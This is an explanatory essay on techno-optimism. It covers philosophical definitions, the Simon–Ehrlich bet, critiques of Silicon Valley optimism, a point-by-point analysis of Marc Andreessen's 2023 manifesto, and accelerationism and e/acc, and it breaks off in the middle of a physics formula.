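# Techno-optimism: the general outlook, Andreessen's 2023 manifesto and its rivals

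## What techno-optimism means, and its defenders and critics before 2023

Techno-optimism is the view that technology does, or will do, more good than harm. Its defenders usually credit new tools and methods with much of the decline in poverty, disease and early death since the eighteenth century, and expect the improvement to continue. Critics answer that the same tools have damaged the climate, or that laws, schools and elections deserve more of the credit. The term drew wide attention in October 2023, when the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto under that name, but the outlook and most of the arguments over it are decades older.

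In ordinary speech, "techno-optimism" covers anything from mild confidence in technology to something close to faith. In 2019 the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, whether technology could get humanity out of climate change. Bezos replied that "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), takes this as a classic example of the outlook. The example leaves open how good a future a techno-optimist must expect, how sure of it they must be, and how much of it technology must bring about.

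### Two definitions

Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology has a "key role" in bringing this about. He treats a stance as a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time, rather like a policy. Techno-optimism comes in degrees. A strong techno-optimist thinks that good will certainly prevail by a long way and that technology is necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks that good might prevail by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive. The stance can concern the present, the future or both, and it applies to technology as a whole, not single gadgets.

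Danaher considered and rejected a simpler definition, on which an optimist merely thinks that technology makes things better. If the only change in a bad world were that everyone got an extra ice cream each week, the world would be better, but nobody would have grounds for optimism about it. He therefore requires that the good outweigh the bad.

Peter Königs, another philosopher, objected in the same year that this is too demanding. He argued that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has no opinion on whether good outweighs bad overall. He also argued that people want to know whether optimism is justified because they have to decide whether to allow a technology, regulate it or stop it. For that decision, they need to know only whether it will make things better or worse.

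Königs's own definition takes risk into account. A person is an optimist about a technology if, given the probability and value of each possible outcome, she thinks we should prefer its arrival to the status quo. She is an optimist if she thinks a benefit is certain, or if she thinks a large benefit is very likely and there is a small chance of negligible harm. But if she thinks the technology has roughly an 80% chance of doing net good and a 20% chance of wiping out humankind, Königs counts her as a pessimist about it.

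He gives no formula, but a simple expected-value calculation shows why. Call the benefit B and the value of everything that extinction would destroy L. The gamble is worth taking only if 0.8 × B is greater than 0.2 × L, so the benefit must be worth more than a quarter of L. Because L includes everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later, few benefits are large enough. An enthusiast could agree with these probabilities and still accept the gamble if she thought that the technology would multiply the value of the whole human future, or that humanity faced a similar risk of extinction without it.

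An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Königs had AI in mind. The worry is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some self-described techno-optimists make an exception to their optimism for AGI.

The two definitions can classify the same person differently. Someone who holds the 80/20 odds about technology as a whole could be a moderate optimist under Danaher's scheme, which requires only that good will probably prevail with technology's help. Someone who expects technology to turn a dreadful world into a merely bad one is an optimist for Königs but not for Danaher. Königs's test is better for disputes about whether to speed up or hold back a technology, because it accounts for a small chance of irreversible loss. But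 it is hard to apply, because "favourable" is vague, as Königs admits, and he does not say how small the risk of extinction must be before we should welcome superintelligent AI.

### Four premises and the people who argued for them

On either definition, optimism rests on premises, not just a cheerful temperament. Danaher lists four, building on a 1966 analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden. The facts premise describes how the world is or will be. The values premise gives the standards for judging it, such as health, freedom or income. The evaluation premise is that, by those standards, good probably prevails over bad. The technology premise is that technology probably plays a key role in this. The best-known optimists before 2023 each worked mainly on one or two of these premises.

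The psychologist Steven Pinker offers facts about the past and present, and an evaluation of them. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he tracks life expectancy, child mortality, infectious disease, poverty, equal rights, democracy, happiness and other measures over some 250 to 300 years, and reports large gains on each. Using so many measures helps him persuade readers with different values, since someone who cares little about income may care a great deal about child deaths. Danaher calls this tactic "pluralistic overwhelm". A critic can still name something that has worsened, such as total carbon emissions. Pinker treats technology as the more immediate cause of progress, and reason, science and humanism as the underlying causes.

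Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people are the most important resource because they find ways around shortages. Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley explained his mechanism in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, look for new deposits, recycle, and invent substitutes. In time, these responses make it abundant again. The mechanism requires property rights, the rule of law and free exchange.

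In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), the British science writer Matt Ridley based his optimism mainly on exchange. He argued that trade brings ideas together so that people can combine them, and that markets reward some of the results and weed out others.

None of this guarantees a good future, but bolder writers have given reasons to expect one. In *Abundance*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler argued that technologies already in sight could meet the material needs of everyone on Earth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" suggests that this could happen soon. It holds that each generation of tools helps people build the next one faster, so technical capability grows exponentially. Danaher places Diamandis and Kurzweil among the transhumanists and techno-utopians, who hope that technology will radically improve the human condition. He notes that people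 with this hope are often gloomy about the present, in which people still age and die.

### Five objections, and the optimism that survives them

Danaher sets out five critiques of these premises. The values critique is that people disagree about the good life, so higher incomes or longer lives may not amount to progress. The treadmill critique is that people adapt to each gain and want more, so they are never satisfied. The unsustainability critique is that growth consumes finite resources and must eventually reverse. The insufficiency critique is that machines alone cannot make the world good, because people can misuse them and because institutions decide which machines people build. The irrationality critique is that nobody can foresee future inventions well enough to be confident about them.

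He thinks the optimist can answer some of these objections better than others. The treadmill affects feelings of satisfaction, but a child who survives an infection has gained something that later adaptation doesn't take away. He largely concedes the objection about insufficiency. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select popular ones, scientists select those that replicate, and regulators select those that fit the rules. None of them selects directly for what is good, so any sound optimism has to depend on institutions as well as technology.

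Danaher considers the irrationality critique the most serious and close to unanswerable. He cites Michael Keary's study of climate models, whose builders often assumed that technology would improve smoothly, although past improvement was uneven and partly due to luck. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's curves and to confident pessimists, who know no more about the future than optimists do.

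Danaher ultimately defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to think it at least possible that technology will help good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on the goals people choose and the institutions they build together. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed. He therefore concludes that people should cultivate this belief and act on it.

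Danaher's argument depends on the step from belief to success, and the evidence for that step comes from individuals. He cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer, and people with idealised views of their partners, tended to do better when they believed they could affect the outcome. A patient who expects treatment to help may keep to it. It is less clear that a hopeful society builds better institutions, since hopeful voters and investors can also decide that precautions are a waste of money. Danaher guards against this by ruling out the belief that all will be well without effort. But many worried people could accept the remaining position, and it gives no general rule for deciding whether to speed up or slow down a particular technology.

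### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Two scholars bet on the question behind the unsustainability critique. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would outrun its resources. Simon challenged him to pick any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In 1980 the two sides made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all, and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices ten years later. Simon would pay the difference if the total price had risen, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total had fallen.

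All five metals fell in price, according to Hannah Ritchie's reconstruction in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Tin and tungsten lost more than 60%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly and would have risen if the bet had ended a year earlier. Copper fell by about 24%, which earned Simon $48 on a $200 stake. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy, in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, put the real fall of the whole basket at 36%, which is only $360 of the original $1,000. The figures agree if the cheque was in 1990 dollars, because a decade of inflation had made the original $1,000 equivalent to nearly $1,600, and 36% of that is $576.

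Simon's victory depended a good deal on the decade. In *Luck or skill* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for all 99 ten-year intervals between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year intervals. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst ten-year periods for the basket. Ritchie examined each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski analysed the bet as if Simon had sold Ehrlich's portfolio short, and concluded that with careful selection Ehrlich should win more often than not.

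The outcome also depended on how prices were measured. Pooley and Tupy divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy them. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019, or 69.9% if wartime years are left out, as a clause in the original contract suggests. Over the whole period, the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold and hourly pay about 236-fold, so an hour's work came to buy nearly eight times as much metal. But pay rises when workers become more productive at anything, so the result is good evidence that workers have grown richer and much weaker evidence that metals have become easier to obtain.

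The long-run price record favours Simon more than the ten-year bets do. Our World in Data finds that real prices of the five metals have mostly fluctuated around the same level since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich's view implied a steep rise. Flat prices fit Simon's public challenge, a bet that raw-material costs would not rise in the long run, but not his bolder forecast that prices would fall.

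Losing the bet did not change Ehrlich's mind. In an account by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he likens Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and remarks, as he passes the tenth floor, on how well things are going. Ehrlich added that metal prices were a minor point and that he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to buffer itself. This argument is stronger, because metals have owners and prices, so a shortage gives somebody a reason to act. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and unless governments tax or cap emissions, no price rises as carbon dioxide builds up.

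Greater efficiency may not close that gap. Danaher reports an example from the optimist Andrew McAfee: an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Total aluminium use still rises if people use more than about 6.7 times as many cans. Critics of techno-optimism point out that total use of many resources has kept rising.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on whether 15 trends, including temperature, farmland per person and tropical forest, would get worse. Simon refused, comparing the offer to betting on the state of the running track when his prediction was about the athletes' performances. His objection was reasonable for farmland, since better yields reduce the land each person needs, but it is harder to apply to a warming climate. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

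### Silicon Valley's version and its critics

Simon's argument came from economics and had little to do with computers, but in the 1990s the American technology industry developed an optimism of its own. In 1995 the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named it the Californian Ideology. They described it as a blend of the 1960s counterculture's distrust of authority, free-market economics and faith in digital technology, promoted mainly by *Wired* magazine. Believers in the ideology expected networks to free individuals from big government and old hierarchies. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money, much of it military, had paid for the early development of computers and the internet, so entrepreneurs who credited the free market were leaving out much of their own history. They also argued that people too poor to buy the machines would get little of the promised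 freedom.

A defender can accept that history and still point out that private firms, competing for customers, made computers cheap enough for billions of people. But the best reply is that Barbrook and Cameron's critique applies to one political use of techno-optimism, not to the general outlook. Marx, Britain's Fabian socialists and the Bolsheviks all expected machinery to transform society and wanted it to be collectively owned, so one can share the Californians' hopes for technology without sharing their view of the state. Defenders who make this reply, however, give up the part of the Californian Ideology that its believers used against regulation.

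In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called technological solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones with technical fixes. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) illustrates it with education. A solutionist sees that some children learn less than others and prescribes laptops or AI tutors. He assumes that learning is an output to optimise before asking why the children fall behind or what their schooling is for.

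An optimist can reply that technical fixes have often worked while the politics stayed unsettled. Better medicine cut child mortality in countries that had neither agreed on the causes of poverty nor removed them. People are also harmed while others wait to understand a problem fully. This reply is strong where everyone agrees on the goal, such as keeping children alive. It is weaker for education or policing, where people disagree about the goal and adopting software may settle the disagreement without a vote.

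To measure excessive trust in technology among those who direct AI, Pérez-Urbina identified 19 leading executives and investors, kept the seven who had written most on the subject, and analysed two texts by each, dated between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted this trust, along with the ways each author handled worries about AI. To score each text, he weighted the labels, adjusted them for length and subtracted the "anti" total from the "pro" total.

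The 14 texts varied widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI each wrote one that scored well on the sceptical side, while Andreessen's two were among the most one-sided in favour of technology. Ten combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved them in technology's favour, often by proposing more technology. Andreessen acknowledged no risks in his manifesto.

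That is some support for Morozov, from a small sample. Pérez-Urbina reports no second coder to check his labels, and he chose the weights himself. He also describes a general shift towards stronger faith in technology after the launch of ChatGPT, based partly on the fact that five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 23% of the time. His scheme also counts any rebuttal of a worry about AI, sound or not, as a point in favour of the doctrine, so an executive who dismisses a real danger can score as high as one who correctly rejects a false alarm.

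## Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto: its argument and the objections

Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 and later co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests in technology start-ups and cryptocurrency. He therefore stands to gain from some of the policies he recommends, which is a good reason to check his claims. His 2023 manifesto drew on two earlier essays.

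### The two earlier essays

Andreessen published *It's Time to Build* in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. He asked why rich countries had run out of swabs, masks and ventilators, and why New York City was appealing for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. He blamed inertia, weak will and regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules to keep competitors out. He ruled out a lack of technical skill, and also a lack of money, because Congress had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks. He made the same complaint about the failure to build housing, schools, factories and transport. He wanted help from both the left and the right, and challenged the left to prove that the public sector could build better hospitals and homes.

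His second essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared in June 2023. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. He called the fear a moral panic, a social contagion that inflates a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria. He also borrowed economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" campaign for restrictions and "bootleggers" profit from them. The AI bootleggers, he argued, are chief executives who want regulation to shut out start-ups, and probably also researchers whose salaries depend on alarm about AI. By the same test, people should distrust Andreessen, who invests in AI companies.

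Andreessen dismissed fears that AI would cause human extinction, damage society through harmful content, or lead to mass unemployment and crippling inequality. He agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI.

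On extinction, Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, pointed out that Andreessen also promised every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Jacobs accused him of giving AI human virtues when he described its benefits and reducing it to code when he described its dangers. The argument also fails because a system can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program, for example, picks moves that lead towards checkmate and blocks an opponent's attempts to prevent it. Safety depends on whether a system's behaviour matches what its developers intended.

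The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed this point in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He called the idea that people will completely control any system they build "obviously false", and noted that the builders of the Chernobyl reactor didn't want it to melt down. Patel published his essay on 13 June 2023, a week after Andreessen's AI essay and four months before the manifesto, though some accounts describe it as a reply to the manifesto.

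### From growth to a duty to accelerate

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words, mostly short declarations, and the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe". Andreessen gives a reading list in place of citations. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. Good things come from economic growth, and technology is the only source of growth that can last forever.
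2. More technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created.
3. Free markets steer technology well. Innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and wages and employment hold up.
4. Slowing AI therefore costs lives and is "a form of murder".

Andreessen reaches the first claim by elimination. He names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in developed countries and resource use has limits, so only technology remains. But new technology depends on people to invent it, and Andreessen himself follows Julian Simon in arguing that more people bring more ideas. If the number of potential inventors falls, technology may slow too, especially if discoveries are getting more expensive, as the economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023). Andreessen, who expects an "intelligence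 takeoff", can reply that AI will take over much of the inventing. He may well be right, but his case for endless growth would then depend on the technology whose risks people dispute most.

His claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is also too strong. Growth pays for hospitals and schools, but a poor society can have friendship and free speech, and a rich one can lack free speech. He also quotes the economist Paul Collier's more careful view that growth is no "cure-all" but that its absence is ruinous. That view is much easier to defend, and it allows for laws and institutions that determine how the money is used.

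### Can technology solve every material problem?

Andreessen supports his second claim with examples: the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, the internet for isolation. They show that technology has often worked, but they don't show that it always will. His 2020 essay contains a good counterexample. Masks and gowns involved "no rocket science whatsoever", he wrote, and rich countries still didn't have enough because they lacked the organisation to supply them.

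A solution may also come too late. Smith, who agrees that more technology is usually the answer, imagines a small band of people who live on fruit from a grove. They learn to cook and digest the seeds, which used to grow into new trees. They eat better for a while, then the grove dies out and they go hungry. Smith's preferred solution is cultivation, which would let them eat some seeds and plant the rest, but it only helps if they learn it while they still have seeds. Andreessen could answer that he claims only that every problem *can* be solved, but then his claim doesn't guarantee that a solution will arrive before the damage becomes permanent.

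Andreessen's answer on climate is nuclear fission, which he proposes as a source of virtually unlimited zero-emission energy. He also notes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago. The fission proposal is serious, but the per-person figure is a poor guide to warming, because warming depends on total emissions and the US population has roughly tripled since 1923.

### What Nordhaus's 2% measures

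Andreessen first defends markets by arguing that prices carry information no central planner could collect. He then cites the Yale economist William Nordhaus for the claim that creators of technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus did estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in the US non-farm business sector after the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*. He put their initial share at about 7%, which shrinks as rivals catch up. In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

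Nordhaus was testing the hopes of investors in the dot-com boom. In one example, he supposed that new internet-era companies could keep 90% of the surplus they created. Their value would then have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. The post-war record suggested they would keep far less.

A share of 2.2% gives a ratio of about 44 to 1, so "50:1" is a fair rounding. But the figure is an average for a whole economy over several decades, and it doesn't show that any particular product is good for society. It measures how economic gains are divided, without subtracting harms that have no market price, such as pollution, or showing which members of society receive the 98%. A company can keep a small share of its product's value and still do great harm to people who never bought the product.

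The estimate also creates a problem for Andreessen's case for free markets. Smith points out that if most of the benefit goes to others, inventors have too little reason to invest, so a market left alone will produce too little innovation. Economists use this argument to justify public research funding, patents and tax credits. Smith adds that government agencies helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, and that the transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a monopoly.

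Andreessen's partial reply is that markets generate the wealth to pay for basic research, so he accepts some public role. But then he cannot treat "statism" simply as an enemy, and he needs to say which kinds of government action help and which get in the way.

### Jobs and wages

Andreessen also says that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best relative to others and buying the rest.

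Suppose an AI system can analyse 100 medical scans or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can analyse one scan or write ten reports. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one scan for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a scan. Total output is highest if the AI concentrates on scans and the person writes reports, so the person still has useful work.

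Ricardo's principle doesn't determine how much that work pays. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1 and produces 100 reports, each report costs one cent, so nobody has a reason to pay the person, who writes ten reports an hour, more than ten cents for that hour. For the person to earn $20 an hour, the AI's time would have to cost $200 an hour. Comparative advantage supports good wages only while AI capacity is scarce and expensive. But Andreessen wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which would remove that scarcity.

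Andreessen could reply that chips and electricity may stay scarce for a long time. In an April 2026 podcast, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he discussed a coming shortage of computing power. He could also reply that a low wage would buy more if AI made most goods nearly free, though this would help less with land and housing than with manufactured goods and software. People who earned little could live on state payments, but Andreessen rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

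His argument on wages has a similar gap. He says markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker adds, and that technology raises wages by raising this productivity. But a machine that replaces workers can raise *average* output per worker while making an additional worker less valuable. Wages have risen enormously over the long run, which supports Andreessen, but in early industrial Britain they lagged behind output per worker for decades.

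In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen tried to answer the objection that AI is different because it could replace all human labour. He argued that prices would collapse, spending power and demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet the new demand. This explains why there would be more work, but not why employers would give it to people if AI could do it more cheaply too.

### "A form of murder"

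Andreessen writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder".

Part of this argument is sound. The victims of delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom a missing treatment would have saved. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. His 2020 essay gives the example of a vaccine that took five years to get regulatory testing approval after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, a delay that led to many deaths.

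But doctors also rely on testing to find out whether a vaccine works and is safe. A rule that delays a good treatment may also stop a harmful one, so it is sensible to weigh the lives each rule would save against those it would lose. Andreessen's word "any" excludes this comparison, because it implies that even a short pause to fix a medical system that misdiagnoses patients would cost lives overall. He also treats AI as one thing, although a government could slow the development of the most powerful general systems and still approve a cancer-screening tool quickly.

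The word "murder" is also a problem. If failing to create a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who chose cryptocurrency over vaccine research would be guilty too. A defender could distinguish between declining to help and forcibly stopping someone else from helping. This reasonable distinction supports a narrower charge against officials who block a treatment they know to be safe and effective, but the charge doesn't cover officials who don't know whether a system is safe.

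The three earlier claims don't settle the matter either. Königs's definition allows someone to believe that technology as a whole has been hugely beneficial and still reject one technology because it carries a small risk of catastrophe. Techno-optimists themselves disagree about how to weigh years of delay against a chance of extinction.

Andreessen's later remarks also weaken the argument that regulating AI leads to deaths. In the April 2026 podcast he argued that both AI utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, because the world is messy and has eight billion people. In *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. If hospitals and other institutions take years to adopt AI, delaying the next model by a few months may cause few deaths. Removing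 those barriers, as he has urged since 2020, might save more lives than avoiding the delay.

### The list of enemies

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology and life for six decades "under varying names", and he gives twelve examples. Three come from debates about technology: "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Four come from business: "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" and "risk management". The other five are mostly environmental: "sustainability", the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals", the "Precautionary Principle", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth".

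Andreessen traces many of the ideas behind the campaign to Communism. He later adds bureaucracy, socialism, monopolies and corruption to the list of enemies, along with universities full of "know-it-all" experts who he says play God with other people's lives. This makes it hard to separate the ideas from the people. He also says that those captured by the ideas suffer from resentment and rage, which diagnoses his opponents without answering them.

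The twelve names cover conflicting positions. Supporters of de-growth want rich economies to shrink, while the Sustainable Development Goals include economic growth. "Trust and safety" is the ordinary name for the teams that remove fraud and child-abuse material from online services. In his AI essay, Andreessen himself accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, but complained that limited rules tend to grow into broad censorship. The manifesto leaves out this argument about where to set limits and treats the whole activity as part of a demoralisation campaign. Smith agrees that de-growth belongs on the list but objects to including "sustainability", because keeping a technological society going indefinitely is one of the aims of innovation.

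Andreessen says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power did use precautionary arguments, but the usual history traces the principle to West Germany's *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which appeared in a 1970 draft of a clean-air law.

Whether the precautionary principle would have stopped "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", as Andreessen's manifesto claims, depends on the version. A strong version forbids any activity until somebody proves it safe, and that could well have ruled out fire. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration would have allowed fire, along with rules about where to light one. It says only that governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

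### Supporters and critics

Tobias Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase both praised the manifesto. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, introducing an interview with Andreessen, wrote that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. In another piece, he argued that its critics "fail basic economics". That charge is fair against anyone who denies that markets and technology have reduced poverty, but not against Smith, who endorsed the manifesto and whose main objection is standard textbook economics.

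The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements. He thought many of the others were exaggerated, and he rejected acceleration where AI might pose an existential risk. His high score doesn't necessarily mean he endorses the manifesto, because it gives "We believe in the truth" the same weight as the claim about murder. A reader could accept nearly all of the statements and still reject the policy on AI.

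Other sympathetic readers objected to the manifesto's treatment of risk. Fortune (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, who founded two AI companies, said he was a techno-optimist too, but that long-term optimism doesn't require ignoring risks. The technology site 404 Media objected to letting markets alone decide how people use AI. It argued that governments, users and others should have a say, and that markets favour venture capitalists.

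Andreessen describes Techno-Optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but several critics disagreed. Another Fortune article described the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism and an attack on collectivism and institutions, and its attacks on socialism and "statism" strongly support that reading. In the *New York Times*, Ezra Klein called the outlook "reactionary futurism", a mix of enthusiasm for new machines and nostalgia for older, harder virtues. Andreessen gives grounds for that description when he praises aggression and conquest and rewrites a line from the Italian Futurist manifesto of 1909, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

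Critics also attacked the manifesto's use of history. The historian Adam Tooze called it an American "faith-based view of history" that served the interests of venture capitalists. The internet scholar Dave Karpf wrote in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023) that reading it was like being told it was 1993 again. The manifesto does resemble the Californian Ideology, including in its faith in markets and the small role it gives to public money. But an old argument can still be correct, and Karpf's comparison is strongest against promises that later experience, such as three decades of the commercial internet, has tested.

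The journalist Elizabeth Spiers found the text "rambling and often contradictory". Some of its contradictions matter to the argument, such as when Andreessen hopes for nearly free intelligence but also promises high wages. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, suggested that it is more useful to identify what is new in such writers' claims and then check whether it is true. The long-run link between technology and living standards is well supported but not new. Andreessen gives little evidence for his much bolder claims that well-paid work is guaranteed even when AI can do everything, and that anyone who slows AI is committing murder.

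## Accelerationism and its labels: Nick Land, e/acc, "decel" and "doomer"

Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a Techno-Optimist too. Many are economists, such as Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, and one, John Galt, is a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The first two names on the list are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, pseudonymous founders of e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, including in AI. The list also includes the British philosopher Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism. Critics have cited the inclusion of Land and Marinetti as evidence that the manifesto has anti-human or fascist roots.

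### What Andreessen took from Land and Marinetti

Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. His essays from that decade treat capitalism and technology as one process that feeds on itself and escapes human control. *Meltdown* (1994) opens with a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth, and predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In the much later *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he compared the modern world to a vehicle whose brakes have failed, arguing that decisions take too long, so "events increasingly just happen".

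Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and keeps the idea of a feedback loop. In his version, technology lowers prices, people spend the savings on other things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet the demand. But he puts humans in charge. "The techno-capital machine works for us", he writes, and he defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". For Land, acceleration leaves less and less room for deliberate choice.

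The manifesto therefore doesn't share Land's anti-humanism, but it doesn't answer his doubts about control either. Buyers have some influence over what companies make because they can refuse a product, but a company can't as easily drop out of a race with its rivals. If a company thinks its next AI model is unsafe but expects a rival to release a similar one within a month, it may go ahead for fear of losing customers and investors. The rival reasons in the same way, so both act deliberately but may produce a result that neither wanted. Rules that bind every company could prevent this, but Andreessen opposes slowing AI at all. He also accepts that machines take some choices away from people, but replies that material abundance gives them more freedom overall. That may be true, but being able to buy more things doesn't give people the power to stop a technology's development.

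Andreessen rewrites a line from Marinetti's Futurist manifesto, which declared that beauty exists only in struggle and that poetry must be a violent attack on unknown forces. He replaces poetry with technology and attributes the line only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". The change makes the violence less metaphorical, because machines can hurt people in ways that poems can't. But his target is still "the forces of the unknown", not a foreign nation or a race.

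Marinetti also glorified war, and in 1919 he helped write the first programme of Mussolini's Fascist movement. Andreessen's politics in the manifesto are very different. He says the best moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies. He calls technology "universalist", meaning that it is indifferent to race, religion and sex. He also names authoritarianism as an enemy and wants liberal democracies to be strong.

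The borrowings show that Andreessen liked these writers' language of conquest and was willing to honour them. He can't dismiss the names as decoration, because he offers the list in place of citations. Land's later politics were also public by then. Evans (2025) describes how Land embraced the illiberal "neoreactionary" ideas of the blogger Curtis Yarvin and explored what he called "hyper-racism". It is reasonable to criticise Andreessen for praising Land without comment. But a reading list can't show which of an author's ideas a reader accepts, especially when the list includes both Marinetti and Bertrand Russell, whom Britain jailed for opposing the First World War. The claim that Andreessen holds fascist views needs evidence from his own arguments and actions.

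### The physics of e/acc

In the early 2010s, a period e-flux (2025) calls "a brief age of manifestos", left-wing writers tried to turn accelerationism against capitalism. E/acc firmly supports capitalism. Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, and many of whom worry about AI. Mother Jones reported that Jezos called giving money to charity "a waste" and recommended investing in start-ups instead.

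In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", that matter driven by a source of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release more energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do work). In their account, life does this, intelligence helps life do it better, and capitalism organises intelligent beings to do it on a larger scale. They therefore want to speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

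The exponential comes from a real result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it says:

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(S/k)

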